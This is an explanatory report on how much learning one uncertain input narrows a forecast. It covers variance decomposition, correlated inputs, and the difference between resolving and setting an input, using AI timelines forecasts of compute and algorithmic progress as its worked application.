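# How much learning one input narrows a forecast built from several, with AI timelines as the application

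## What a forecast's spread is and what it means to resolve an input

A forecast of one uncertain quantity usually depends on estimates of several others. An AI timelines forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. It depends on how fast developers add computing power, how fast their algorithms improve, and how much computing power that level of ability requires. These quantities are the forecast's inputs, and nobody knows any of them exactly. Learning the true value of one input would usually narrow the forecast. The amount of narrowing depends on how uncertain that input was, whether it tends to vary with the others, and how the calculation combines them. The same is true of forecasts of harvests or construction budgets. This report uses AI timelines because forecasters have published models with explicit inputs, and the true values of some of those inputs have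 since become known.

### Distributions, percentiles and standard deviations

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every range of values a quantity might take. Percentiles are the easiest way to read one. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below the 50th (the median), and a 90% chance of falling below the 90th. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile therefore holds 80% of the probability, and forecasters often call it an 80% interval.

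The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes with a forecast of this kind. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, forecast when an AI would be able to replace the entire coding staff of a project building advanced AI. After adjusting the model's output by judgment, Lifland put the 10th percentile at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. The 10th percentile is five years before the median, while the 90th is more than fifty years after it.

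Variance and standard deviation each measure spread with a single number. The variance is the average squared distance of the quantity from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the quantity. For a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve), about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, and the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 2.56 standard deviations. These conversions don't work for a forecast as lopsided as Lifland's. A forecast that leaves some probability for "never" has no finite standard deviation, which is one reason forecasters state their dates as percentiles.

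Variance is easier to calculate with, but standard deviation is closer to what people mean by "how unsure I am". Removing half of the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29%, so learning an input that "explains half the uncertainty" narrows the forecast less than a reader might expect.

### Growth in orders of magnitude

The inputs to AI progress grow by multiplication. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, grows fivefold a year for frontier language models, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026). The dashboard also gives this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so growth in OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor, and log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7. Two years at this pace multiply compute by 5 × 5 = 25, which adds 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 OOMs.

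Logarithms turn products into sums, because log(a × b) = log a + log b. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys, 2.5 for investment in hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the calculation becomes 0.176 + 0.398 + 0.477 = 1.051 a year. Genewein and colleagues add that each factor is uncertain and the uncertainties compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

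Working in OOMs also makes that uncertainty easier to handle. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that improvements in algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In factors, the interval is lopsided, extending 8 below the best guess and 40 above. In OOMs, it runs from 0.3 to 1.7 around a center of 1.0, which is symmetric. If the distribution is normal on that scale, its standard deviation is 1.4 / 2.56, or about 0.55 OOM a year. Adding the 0.7 OOM a year from training compute, treated for now as certain, moves the interval to between 1.0 and 2.4 OOMs without changing its width. In factors, the same change takes the interval from "2 to 50" to "10 to 250", which makes it much harder to see that the uncertainty has not changed.

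### Effective compute and the gap that a timelines forecast closes

Effective compute puts hardware and software on one scale. Suppose capability rises along a curve as developers use more training compute. A better algorithm shifts the curve so that the same capability takes, for example, a third of the compute. Developers who use as much compute as before then get the capability that would previously have taken three times as much. Epoch AI therefore defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

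The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI language models roughly four years apart, illustrates the arithmetic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, uses Epoch AI's estimates of 1.9 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, an increase of about 4 OOMs. It then adds 0.7 to 1.7 OOMs for better pretraining algorithms, a factor of 5 to 50, and concludes that effective compute grew by a factor of somewhere between 10⁵ and 10⁶.

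The single scale is useful only if capability depends on the product of training compute and the algorithmic multiplier, not on how much each contributes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes that assumption explicit. It measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task (by the time a skilled human needs) that an AI completes at a stated success rate, and treats the time horizon as a function of that product. The time horizon's growth rate is then the sum of the growth rates of compute and the multiplier, times a factor for how strongly the time horizon responds to compute. An extra OOM from either source has the same effect. This is an approximation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, in which case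 an algorithm has no single multiplier.

With effective compute in hand, most timelines models take a common form. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires, projects how fast effective compute will grow, and looks for the year in which the second passes the first. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool from 2023, is an especially plain example. Its milestone is AI whose wide deployment would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The milestone becomes achievable in the first year in which

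algorithmic multiplier × dollars spent on the training run × operations per dollar > required operations.

Every term in this inequality is uncertain, and several have ceilings, such as a maximum share of world output that anyone would spend on one training run. No simple formula gives the resulting distribution of dates, so the tool uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input from that input's distribution, computes the year in which the inequality first holds, and repeats this many times. The forecast probability of reaching the milestone by 2050 is the share of draws in which it has arrived by then. With the tool's default settings that share was 85%, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles fell in 2025, 2029 and 2084. In 9% of the draws, the milestone had still not arrived by 2100.

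Later models keep this structure but change its parts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report based the requirement on the human brain. The AI Futures Project based it on the trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and modeled AI systems speeding up the research that improves algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways of setting the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

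### An example with three inputs

A much smaller forecast is enough to show how spread behaves. Let Y be the growth in effective compute, in OOMs, between now and some fixed date, and let

Y = C + A + D,

where C is the contribution of training compute, A that of algorithms and D that of data.

| Input | Standard deviation (OOMs) | The same as a factor | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, compute | 1.0 | 10 | 1.00 |
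| A, algorithms | 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.64 |
| D, data | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.16 |

Y is an amount of growth by a fixed date, rather than a date, because an amount of growth is a plain sum. Finding a date requires dividing the remaining gap by the growth rate, and division affects spread differently than addition does.

The standard deviations are illustrative, not estimated, and are probably too small for a forecast many years ahead. If the yearly rate of software progress is constant but unknown, the error accumulates each year. At the 0.55 OOM a year implied by Epoch AI's interval, it passes 0.8 OOM after about eighteen months. The example still works because, for given correlations, each input's share of Y's variance depends only on the relative sizes of the standard deviations. Doubling all three leaves every share unchanged.

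Treating data as a separate added term is a more serious simplification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress, with yearly growth of about 5 times, 2 to 6 times and 2.5 times, but adding up all three rates would count some growth twice. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of a model times the amount of data it trains on, so a bigger dataset is already counted in C. Better data is mostly counted in A, because the usual estimates of algorithmic progress include anything that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's essay suggests that data quality accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project has no separate data term and implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, though Lifland lengthened the resulting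 timeline partly because data might turn out scarcer than that. D is best read as whatever data adds or takes away beyond its effects on C and A.

### Resolving an input and setting an input

Two inputs are correlated if knowing that one came out high changes what you expect of the other. The correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the inputs tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. Compute and algorithms are plausibly positively correlated, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

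When a forecaster learns the value of C, the right distribution for Y becomes the conditional distribution of Y given that value. The forecaster can approximate it from a Monte Carlo run by discarding every draw in which C differs noticeably from the value learned and looking at Y in the draws that remain. If high C tended to come with high A, the distribution of A also differs in the remaining draws. Resolving an input means making this whole update, whereas setting C means typing a value for it into the model and leaving the distributions of A and D unchanged.

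The difference between setting an input and resolving it can be large. Suppose the distributions are normal, C and A have a correlation of 0.5, D is independent of both, and C comes in 1.0 OOM above its mean. Setting C raises the mean of Y by 1.0 OOM and leaves the standard deviation of A at 0.8. Resolving C also raises the mean of A by 0.4 OOM, so the mean of Y rises by 1.4 OOM, and the standard deviation of A drops to about 0.69.

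Published models differ on whether setting an input and resolving it give different answers. Epoch AI's 2023 tool samples the growth of spending and the growth of algorithmic efficiency independently, so setting either one gives the same answer as resolving it. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress comes from experiments that consume compute, and in the long run its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth of total research compute in their model also halves the growth of the time horizon. Resolving the path of compute in this model therefore also resolves a good deal of the uncertainty about algorithms.

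Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) resolved a quantity this way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated from a METR report that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical pace, then kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched this figure. The filter changed the distributions of all the other parameters that bear on such a speedup, whereas simply entering 1.7 would have left them unchanged.

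Forecasters seldom learn an input's exact value, and the remaining error means the forecast narrows less than it would if the input were fully resolved. Even for GPT-4, a model the public could already use, Epoch AI's estimate of training compute, as quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, has a 90% interval that spans a factor of about five. If the uncertainty is normally distributed in orders of magnitude (OOMs), that interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 OOMs.

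How much a forecast narrows can also depend on the input's value. In a forecast of dates, learning that growth is fast bunches the possible dates together, while learning that it is slow can leave them scattered over decades. A general measure therefore has to average over the values the input might take. The remaining variance is the forecast's average variance after the forecaster learns the input, and the explained variance is the average reduction in variance from learning it.

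### Movement, narrowing and accuracy

People who ask what they would gain by knowing an input may mean how far the central estimate would move, how much the spread would shrink, or whether the forecast would get closer to the truth. Explained variance measures an input's value by how much the spread would shrink.

A forecast's spread can shrink while its central estimate stays the same. In the example, suppose that the inputs are independent and that C turns out exactly at its mean. The central estimate of Y does not move, but the standard deviation of Y falls from 1.34 to 0.89 OOM, just as it would have if C had been a surprise. The August 2026 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues were a little like this. Their dates became only slightly earlier, but new methods and evidence left them "somewhat more confident". The central estimate can also move without anyone resolving an input. When the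 AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median for full automation of coding shifted later by three to five years, mainly because the new model treated AI's effect on the speed of research differently. New data played a smaller part.

Accuracy depends on how the forecast compares with what happens. If the distributions are right, narrowing the forecast also makes it more accurate on average, because the average squared error of the mean, used as a forecast, is the remaining variance. If they are wrong, a forecaster can resolve an input correctly, narrow the forecast by the right formula and still end up confident and wrong, because the model gave the other inputs too little spread or left something out. The August forecasts could be checked against new evidence within three months. Even the most aggressive of the model-based distributions had given less than a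 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November 2026, and 1.7 was the figure Lifland and colleagues then drew from METR's report. One such surprise does not prove that the distributions were too narrow, since events with a 4% chance should happen about one time in twenty-five. The forecasters took it as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the reason.

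## Exact results when inputs add up

For any forecast with finite variance, the explained variance and the remaining variance add up to the original variance, whatever the shape of the distribution and however the inputs combine. When the forecast is a plain sum, such as Y = C + A + D, both parts also have short formulas, so a forecaster can calculate in advance how much learning an input should narrow the forecast.

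### The law of total variance

Let Y be the quantity to forecast and X one of its inputs. The letter E stands for an average over the probability distribution, and a vertical bar means "given". So E[Y|X] is the mean of Y for a given value of X, and Var(Y|X) is the variance that Y still has at that value. The law of total variance is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X]).

E[Var(Y|X)] is the remaining variance and Var(E[Y|X]) is the explained variance. TU Berlin's online statistics lesson *Conditional Variance and the Law of Total Variance* uses the term "unexplained variance" for the remaining variance.

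The proof takes a few lines. Write μ for the mean of Y, and m for E[Y|X], the forecaster's updated mean. The distance of Y from μ splits into two steps:

Y − μ = (Y − m) + (m − μ).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

Var(Y) = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − μ)²] + 2E[(Y − m)(m − μ)].

For a given value of X, m − μ is a fixed number, and Y − m averages zero because m is the mean of Y at that value. Their product therefore averages zero for every value of X, so the last term is zero. At each value of X, the average of (Y − m)² is Var(Y|X), so E[(Y − m)²] equals E[Var(Y|X)]. The updated mean m averages μ, so E[(m − μ)²] equals Var(E[Y|X]), which completes the proof.

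E[(m − μ)²] is both the expected reduction in variance from learning X and the expected squared movement of the forecaster's mean. The actual reduction and squared movement can differ in a particular case, such as when C turns out to be exactly at its mean. A forecaster who is sure that a piece of news won't move the mean should not expect it to reduce the variance either.

Because a variance is never negative, learning an input cannot raise the forecast's variance on average, but it can in a particular case. Suppose a forecaster gives a new training method a 10% chance of working at large scale, and a small trial gives the correct result 90% of the time whether or not the method works. Let Y be 1 if the method works and 0 if it doesn't, so Y has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The trial has an 18% chance of giving a good result, which would raise the probability that the method works to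 50% and the variance to 0.25. A bad result would lower the probability to about 1% and the variance to about 0.012. The average variance after the trial is 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.82 × 0.012, or about 0.055, which is lower than 0.09, but a good result leaves the forecaster much less certain than before. Cook (2026) makes the same point in *Posterior variance* about a standard model for estimating an unknown probability, where surprising data can increase the variance.

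If X and Y are jointly normal, meaning every weighted sum of them is normal, and have correlation ρ, the variance of Y left after learning X is Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²). As TU Berlin points out, that amount is the same whatever the value of X. The standard deviation left is √(1 − ρ²) times the original, which falls slowly at first as the correlation strengthens. Learning an input that has a correlation of 0.5 with the forecast cuts the standard deviation by 13%, and cutting it in half takes a correlation of 0.87.

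### Independent inputs

The variances of independent quantities add, whether or not the quantities are normally distributed. If C, A and D are independent, the variance of Y is therefore 1.00 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.80, and its standard deviation is 1.34 OOM. Learning C removes the 1.00 that C contributed and leaves the uncertainty in A and D unchanged, so the variance of Y falls to 0.80 and its standard deviation to 0.89 OOM. This is a 56% reduction in variance but only a one-third reduction in standard deviation.

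| Learned | Variance removed | Share of variance | Standard deviation left (OOMs) | Fall in standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 1.00 | 56% | 0.89 | 33% |
| A | 0.64 | 36% | 1.08 | 20% |
| D | 0.16 | 9% | 1.28 | 5% |
| C and A | 1.64 | 91% | 0.40 | 70% |

Shares of variance add up, within rounding, but reductions in standard deviation don't. Learning both C and A cuts the standard deviation by 70%, well over the sum of the 33% and 20% cuts from learning each alone. If C is learned first, the standard deviation falls by 0.45 OOM, and learning A then lowers it by another 0.49, even though A is the less uncertain of the two. Resolving a large uncertainty always reduces the standard deviation more when it comes last than when it comes first.

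The arithmetic is discouraging for a forecast with many inputs of similar size. With n independent inputs that have equal variances, learning one removes 1/n of the variance and cuts the standard deviation by

1 − √(1 − 1/n).

Learning one of three equally uncertain inputs cuts the standard deviation of the forecast by 18%, and learning one of ten cuts it by 5%. Halving the standard deviation requires removing three quarters of the variance, so a forecaster with ten such inputs would have to learn eight of them. Inputs are rarely equally uncertain, though, and because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the more uncertain ones account for a disproportionate share of it. If one input out of ten has twice the standard deviation of the others, it accounts for 4/13 of the variance, and learning it cuts the standard deviation of the forecast by 17%.

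### Learning an input with some error

Suppose the forecaster gets an estimate of C whose error is normal, independent of everything else, and has a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM. If C is normal too, the calculation is easiest with precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The forecaster's precision after seeing the estimate is the precision before it plus the precision of the estimate:

1/1.00 + 1/0.25 = 1 + 4 = 5.

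The variance of C is now 1/5, or 0.20. The variance of Y is therefore 0.20 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.00, and its standard deviation is 1.0 OOM. This is a 25% reduction, whereas learning C exactly would have reduced it by 33%. The estimate accounts for four fifths of the total precision, so the forecaster's mean for C moves four fifths of the way to the estimated value.

Cook notes that in this model every new data point raises the precision, but the gains shrink quickly. A second, independent estimate of C with the same error would raise the precision of C to 9 and lower the standard deviation of Y to 0.95. Further estimates of C could never bring the standard deviation of Y below 0.89, because A and D would still be unknown.

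How much an estimate of C narrows the forecast depends on the size of its error relative to the forecaster's prior uncertainty about C. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4's training compute has an error of roughly 0.2 OOM. An estimate of C with the same error would leave the standard deviation of Y at 0.92, close to what exact knowledge would give. An estimate with an error of 1.0 OOM, as large as the prior uncertainty about C, would leave it at 1.14.

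### Correlated inputs

The covariance of two inputs is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If C and A have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.40. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, write this out for a linear model with any number of inputs, and the covariance terms disappear when the inputs are independent. If D is independent of C and A, then

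Var(Y) = 1.00 + 0.64 + 0.16 + 2 × 0.40 = 2.60,

and the standard deviation is 1.61 OOM. The correlation has widened the forecast from 1.34, because high compute now tends to come with good algorithms and low compute with poor ones.

To find out what learning C removes, it helps to split A into a part that moves with C and a part that doesn't. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables*, treat correlated inputs this way in general. For jointly normal inputs the split is

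A = (mean of A) + 0.4 × (C − mean of C) + R.

The coefficient 0.4 is Cov(C,A)/Var(C). The remainder R is independent of C and has a variance of 0.64 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.48. Putting this expression for A into the forecast gives

Y = (mean of Y) + 1.4 × (C − mean of C) + R + (D − mean of D).

Once the forecaster knows C, the term with 1.4 in it is no longer uncertain, which removes a variance of 1.4² × 1.00 = 1.96. R and D are still unknown, and their variances add up to 0.64. The standard deviation of Y therefore falls from 1.61 to 0.80, a cut of 50%, compared with 33% when the inputs were independent.

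The number 1.4 is Cov(C,Y)/Var(C), the amount by which the mean of Y rises for each extra OOM of C. Squaring it and multiplying by Var(C) gives the general formula:

explained variance = Cov(C,Y)² / Var(C).

If the correlation is instead −0.5, high compute tends to come with weak algorithmic progress. The covariance is −0.40 and the variance of Y is 1.80 − 0.80 = 1.00. Each extra OOM of C raises the mean of Y by only 0.6, because the forecaster also lowers the estimate of A by 0.4. Learning C removes 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance and leaves 0.64. The standard deviation falls 20%, from 1.00 to 0.80.

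The forecaster ends up with a standard deviation of 0.80 in both cases because only R and D are still uncertain. The variance of R depends on the square of the correlation, so C is equally informative about A whether the two move together or in opposite directions. The sign does affect how wide the forecast was beforehand, since a positive correlation makes the surprises in C and A reinforce each other and a negative one makes them cancel. This difference in initial width accounts for most of the difference between a 50% cut and a 20% cut.

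| Correlation of C and A | Standard deviation before | After resolving C | Fall | After setting C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.8 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 13% | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1.34 | 0.89 | 33% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 0.62 | 64% | 0.89 |

At a correlation of −0.8, learning A does nothing to the spread of Y. The covariance of C and A is −0.8 × 1.0 × 0.8 = −0.64, which exactly offsets the variance of A:

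Cov(A,Y) = Var(A) + Cov(A,C) = 0.64 − 0.64 = 0.

The explained variance is therefore zero. If the forecaster learns that algorithms will do 0.5 OOM better than expected, they should lower their estimate of compute by 0.5 OOM, which leaves the mean and standard deviation of Y unchanged. An input that explains no variance alone can still be worth learning alongside another. Learning C alone leaves a standard deviation of 0.62, while learning both C and A leaves only the 0.40 that comes from D.

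When inputs are correlated, their separate explained variances also no longer add up to the total. At a correlation of 0.5, learning C would remove 1.96 from the variance of Y, learning A 1.69 and learning D 0.16. These add up to 147% of the variance, because C and A each carry some information about the other. At −0.5 they add up to 61%. Dividing the variance among correlated inputs into shares that add up to 100% requires a further convention, and the indices that rank inputs use different ones.

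Even without normal distributions, Cov(C,Y)²/Var(C) is exact whenever the updated mean of Y is a straight-line function of C, and otherwise it is a lower limit. In TU Berlin's equivalent statement, the explained share of the variance is at least the squared correlation between the input and the forecast. A forecaster with a Monte Carlo run can therefore square the correlation between an input's draws and the resulting forecasts to get, apart from sampling error, a minimum for the share of variance that learning the input would remove on average. This minimum can be far below the true share when inputs multiply or limit one another, because the updated mean may then bend sharply.

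### What it costs to assume independence

Forecasters often draw their inputs independently because they have no estimate of the correlation. If the true correlation between C and A is 0.5, a forecaster who assumes zero reports a standard deviation of 1.34 instead of 1.61. That forecaster's 80% interval extends 1.72 OOM on either side of the mean and contains the true value only 71% of the time.

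After learning C, the same forecaster reports a spread of 0.89 when the correct spread is 0.80. The reported spread was too small before and is now too large, so the forecaster believes that learning C cut it by a third when it should have cut it by half. The mean is also wrong whenever C differs from what the forecaster expected, because the forecaster leaves the estimate of A unchanged.

Averaged over all the values C might take, 0.89 accurately describes the spread of this forecaster's errors. The error is the difference between A + D and its mean, and A + D has a variance of 0.80, so its standard deviation is 0.89. Ignoring the correlation makes the forecaster overconfident before learning C. After the forecaster learns C, ignoring the correlation wastes information, and the errors tend to fall in a direction the forecaster could have predicted.

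The overconfidence gets much worse as the number of inputs grows, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of inputs. With n inputs of equal variance σ² and the same correlation r between every pair,

Var(Y) = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)r].

Treating a correlation of r = 0.2 as zero, as many people would, understates the standard deviation by 15% for three inputs and by 40% for ten. *One Number to Correlate Them All* (Harris, 2023), a paper on estimating the cost of large projects, puts the understatement at about 80% for a project with 100 cost elements. The formula gives 78%.

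The value of learning one input changes just as much. Under the same assumptions, and with jointly normal inputs, one input explains a share of the variance equal to

[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For ten inputs and r = 0.2, the share is 28%, so learning one input cuts the standard deviation by 15%, compared with 5% for independent inputs. As n grows, the share falls toward r. A forecaster with a hundred mildly correlated inputs can therefore still learn something substantial from one of them, which would be practically impossible if they were independent.

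The standard guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) gives an extreme example. A technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. If the reference is off, all ten are off by the same amount, so the uncertainty of the total is 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Treating the ten errors as independent would wrongly give 0.32 ohm. Learning the exact value of one resistor would reveal the reference's error and therefore the values of the other nine, so the uncertainty would fall from 1 ohm to practically nothing. If the errors were assumed independent, it would fall only from 0.32 to 0.30 ohm.

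In public budgeting, ignoring correlation usually makes estimates overconfident. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* warns that doing so will likely understate the spread of a project's total cost and create "a false sense of confidence in the estimate". In an airframe production estimate from GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements*, adding a correlation of 0.9 between related elements raises the median only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, but raises the 80th percentile by $24 million. Someone who checked only the median would conclude that correlation doesn't matter, and AI timelines forecasters who quote only a median year could make the same mistake.

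For elements with no data on how they vary together, GAO considers a nominal correlation better than none, and cites a US government handbook that uses 0.3 as its default. Applying 0.3 to every pair in the example, including the pairs with D, gives Y a standard deviation of 1.65. Learning C cuts this by 44%, to 0.93. That is slightly more than the 0.89 left in the independent case, because A and D are still positively correlated once C is known. The default is a guess, and it has the wrong sign for inputs that offset each other. If the true correlation between C and A were −0.5, assuming independence would give a standard deviation of 1.34 when the correct value is 1.00, and using a positive default would overstate it further.

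### Resolving C and setting C

Setting C doesn't change the distributions of A and D, so the remaining variance is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.89, whatever the correlation ρ between C and A. Resolving C leaves the same standard deviation when ρ is zero and a smaller one otherwise. Each OOM of C adds 1.0 to the mean of Y when the forecaster sets C, and 1 + 0.8ρ when the forecaster resolves it.

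With a strong negative correlation, setting an input can even widen the forecast. At −0.8, Y starts with a standard deviation of only 0.72 because surprises in C and A mostly cancel. Fixing C while A keeps its full spread removes the cancellation, and the standard deviation rises to 0.89. A forecaster who moves a slider in a model and sees the distribution widen may be seeing this effect. Resolving an input can't widen the forecast on average, by the law of total variance.

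Researchers who explain the predictions of machine learning models have argued over the same distinction for years. A common method credits each input with a share of a prediction by measuring how the prediction changes when that input is known rather than unknown. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, concluded that an unknown input should keep its ordinary distribution, even when the known inputs are informative about it. They based this on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and intervening to fix it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, contrasts their view with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who took the opposite position for work on risk management. The objection to the first view is that fixing inputs one by one feeds a model combinations that never occur in the data, which can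 produce implausibly large effects when inputs are highly correlated. According to the review, the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

Whether to set C or resolve it depends on the question. Setting C shows how the model's output responds to C, which is useful for finding bugs and seeing what drives the calculation. Working out what one would believe about Y after learning C requires resolving C.

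### Where correlations come from

Two inputs can be correlated because they share a cause. In GAO's example, a contractor's productivity affects the cost of every part that the contractor builds, so those costs tend to rise and fall together. Investment in AI could be a common cause of C and A, since it pays for both computing power and researchers. Suppose that investment accounts for half the variance of C and half the variance of A, that it pushes both in the same direction, and that nothing else connects them. Their correlation is then 0.5. Learning the level of investment removes 1.62 of the 2.60 variance of Y and leaves a standard deviation of 0.99. Learning C instead leaves a smaller standard deviation, 0.80, even though investment causes the correlation, because the part of C's variation that doesn't come from investment also affects Y.

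JCGM recommends handling a common cause by adding it to the model as an input. In this example, C and A are independent given the level of investment, so a forecaster can draw them separately at each level without losing the correlation. This is usually easier than guessing a correlation coefficient, since more people have opinions about investment than about whether a correlation is 0.4 or 0.6.

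One input can also drive another. Harris calls it functional correlation when an estimator calculates one cost from another, such as the cost of systems engineering from the cost of hardware. Compute may drive algorithms through the experiments it makes possible, and through methods that help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target, which took more compute. If more compute brings better algorithms in this way, a forecaster can model the dependence by calculating A from C. Fixing C then changes A as well, and gives the same answer as resolving C, provided that whatever else affects A is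 independent of C.

Algorithms may also influence compute. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) argues that AI developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for instance in smaller experiments. A developer with a promising method has more reason to pay for a large run.

The cause of the correlation doesn't matter to someone who only observes C. At a correlation of 0.5, learning that C is 1.0 OOM below its mean should lower the mean of Y by 1.4 OOM in all of these cases. The cause does matter when someone intervenes. Suppose governments cap the chip supply, which holds C 1.0 OOM below its mean. If compute drives algorithms, Y still falls by 1.4. If investment drives both, and the cap leaves spending on researchers unchanged, A doesn't change and Y falls by only 1.0. Y also falls by 1.0 if good algorithms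 lead developers to buy more compute. In these last two cases, setting C in a model correctly represents the cap, though it would misrepresent news about C.

Finally, two inputs can be correlated in a forecaster's mind because their estimates share data, even if nothing connects the inputs in the world. JCGM gives the example of using one thermometer to correct two different measurements. If the thermometer reads high, both corrections are wrong. Estimates of algorithmic progress often share data with estimates of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress partly by finding newer models that match the capability of older ones with less training compute. If the compute figure for a newer model is 0.2 OOM too high, the estimate of growth in compute is 0.2 OOM too high and the estimated saving from algorithms is 0.2 OOM too low. These errors are perfectly negatively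 correlated and cancel in the sum, so correcting the figure would change both inputs but not the estimate of past growth in effective compute. The errors cancel in a forecast only to the extent that the forecaster projects both rates over the same period.

A similar trade-off arises in statistical fits. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of larger models and datasets. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They note that developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes the contributions hard to tell apart. A fit that attributes more of the improvement to scale has to attribute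 less to algorithms, so the errors in the two estimates tend to have opposite signs.

Several of these sources can act at once, and if they are independent, their covariances add. If investment contributed a covariance of 0.40 between C and A, and errors from shared data contributed −0.40, the correlation would be zero, and learning only the value of C would not change the forecaster's view of A. The forecaster would still have reason to raise the estimate of A after learning that C was high because investment was high, and to lower it after learning that C was high because someone had misread the old compute figures.

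## When inputs multiply, divide or limit one another

When independent inputs add up, learning one of them leaves the same spread whatever its value turns out to be. A forecast of a date behaves differently, because the forecaster has to divide:

years needed = remaining gap ÷ growth rate.

The gap is the effective compute still needed, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the growth rate is in OOMs per year. Halving the growth rate doubles the time each OOM takes, so the same uncertainty about the gap becomes twice as many years of uncertainty about the date.

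### A gap divided by a rate

Suppose the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 6 OOM and a standard deviation of 2 OOM. Growth is independent of the gap, with an 80% chance of being 1 OOM a year and a 20% chance of being 0.5 OOM a year.

| What the forecaster knows | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) | 10th to 90th percentile (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet about growth | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 to 12.0 |
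| Growth is 1 OOM a year | 6 | 2 | 3.4 to 8.6 |
| Growth is 0.5 OOM a year | 12 | 4 | 6.9 to 17.1 |

Learning the growth rate changes the variance of the forecast date from 12.16 to 4 if growth is fast, or to 16 if growth is slow. The average variance afterwards is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4, so learning the growth rate removes 47% of the variance on average, consistent with the law of total variance. There is still a one-in-five chance that growth is slow and the forecaster ends up less sure of the date than before.

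To get the mean, the forecaster divides each possible gap by each possible growth rate and then averages the results, which gives 7.2 years. Dividing the mean gap by the mean growth rate, 0.9, gives 6.7 years, which is too short.

Slow growth widens the forecast in years but not in proportion. Once the forecaster knows the growth rate, the 90th percentile is 2.5 times the 10th, whether growth is fast or slow. Before, it was 3.3 times. This follows from taking logarithms, since

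log(years needed) = log(gap) − log(growth rate)

is a plain sum again, and the results for sums apply to it. Someone who wants to know whether the milestone is nearer to five years away or to fifty can work on that scale, and will find that either answer about growth helps. Someone planning a budget year by year can't.

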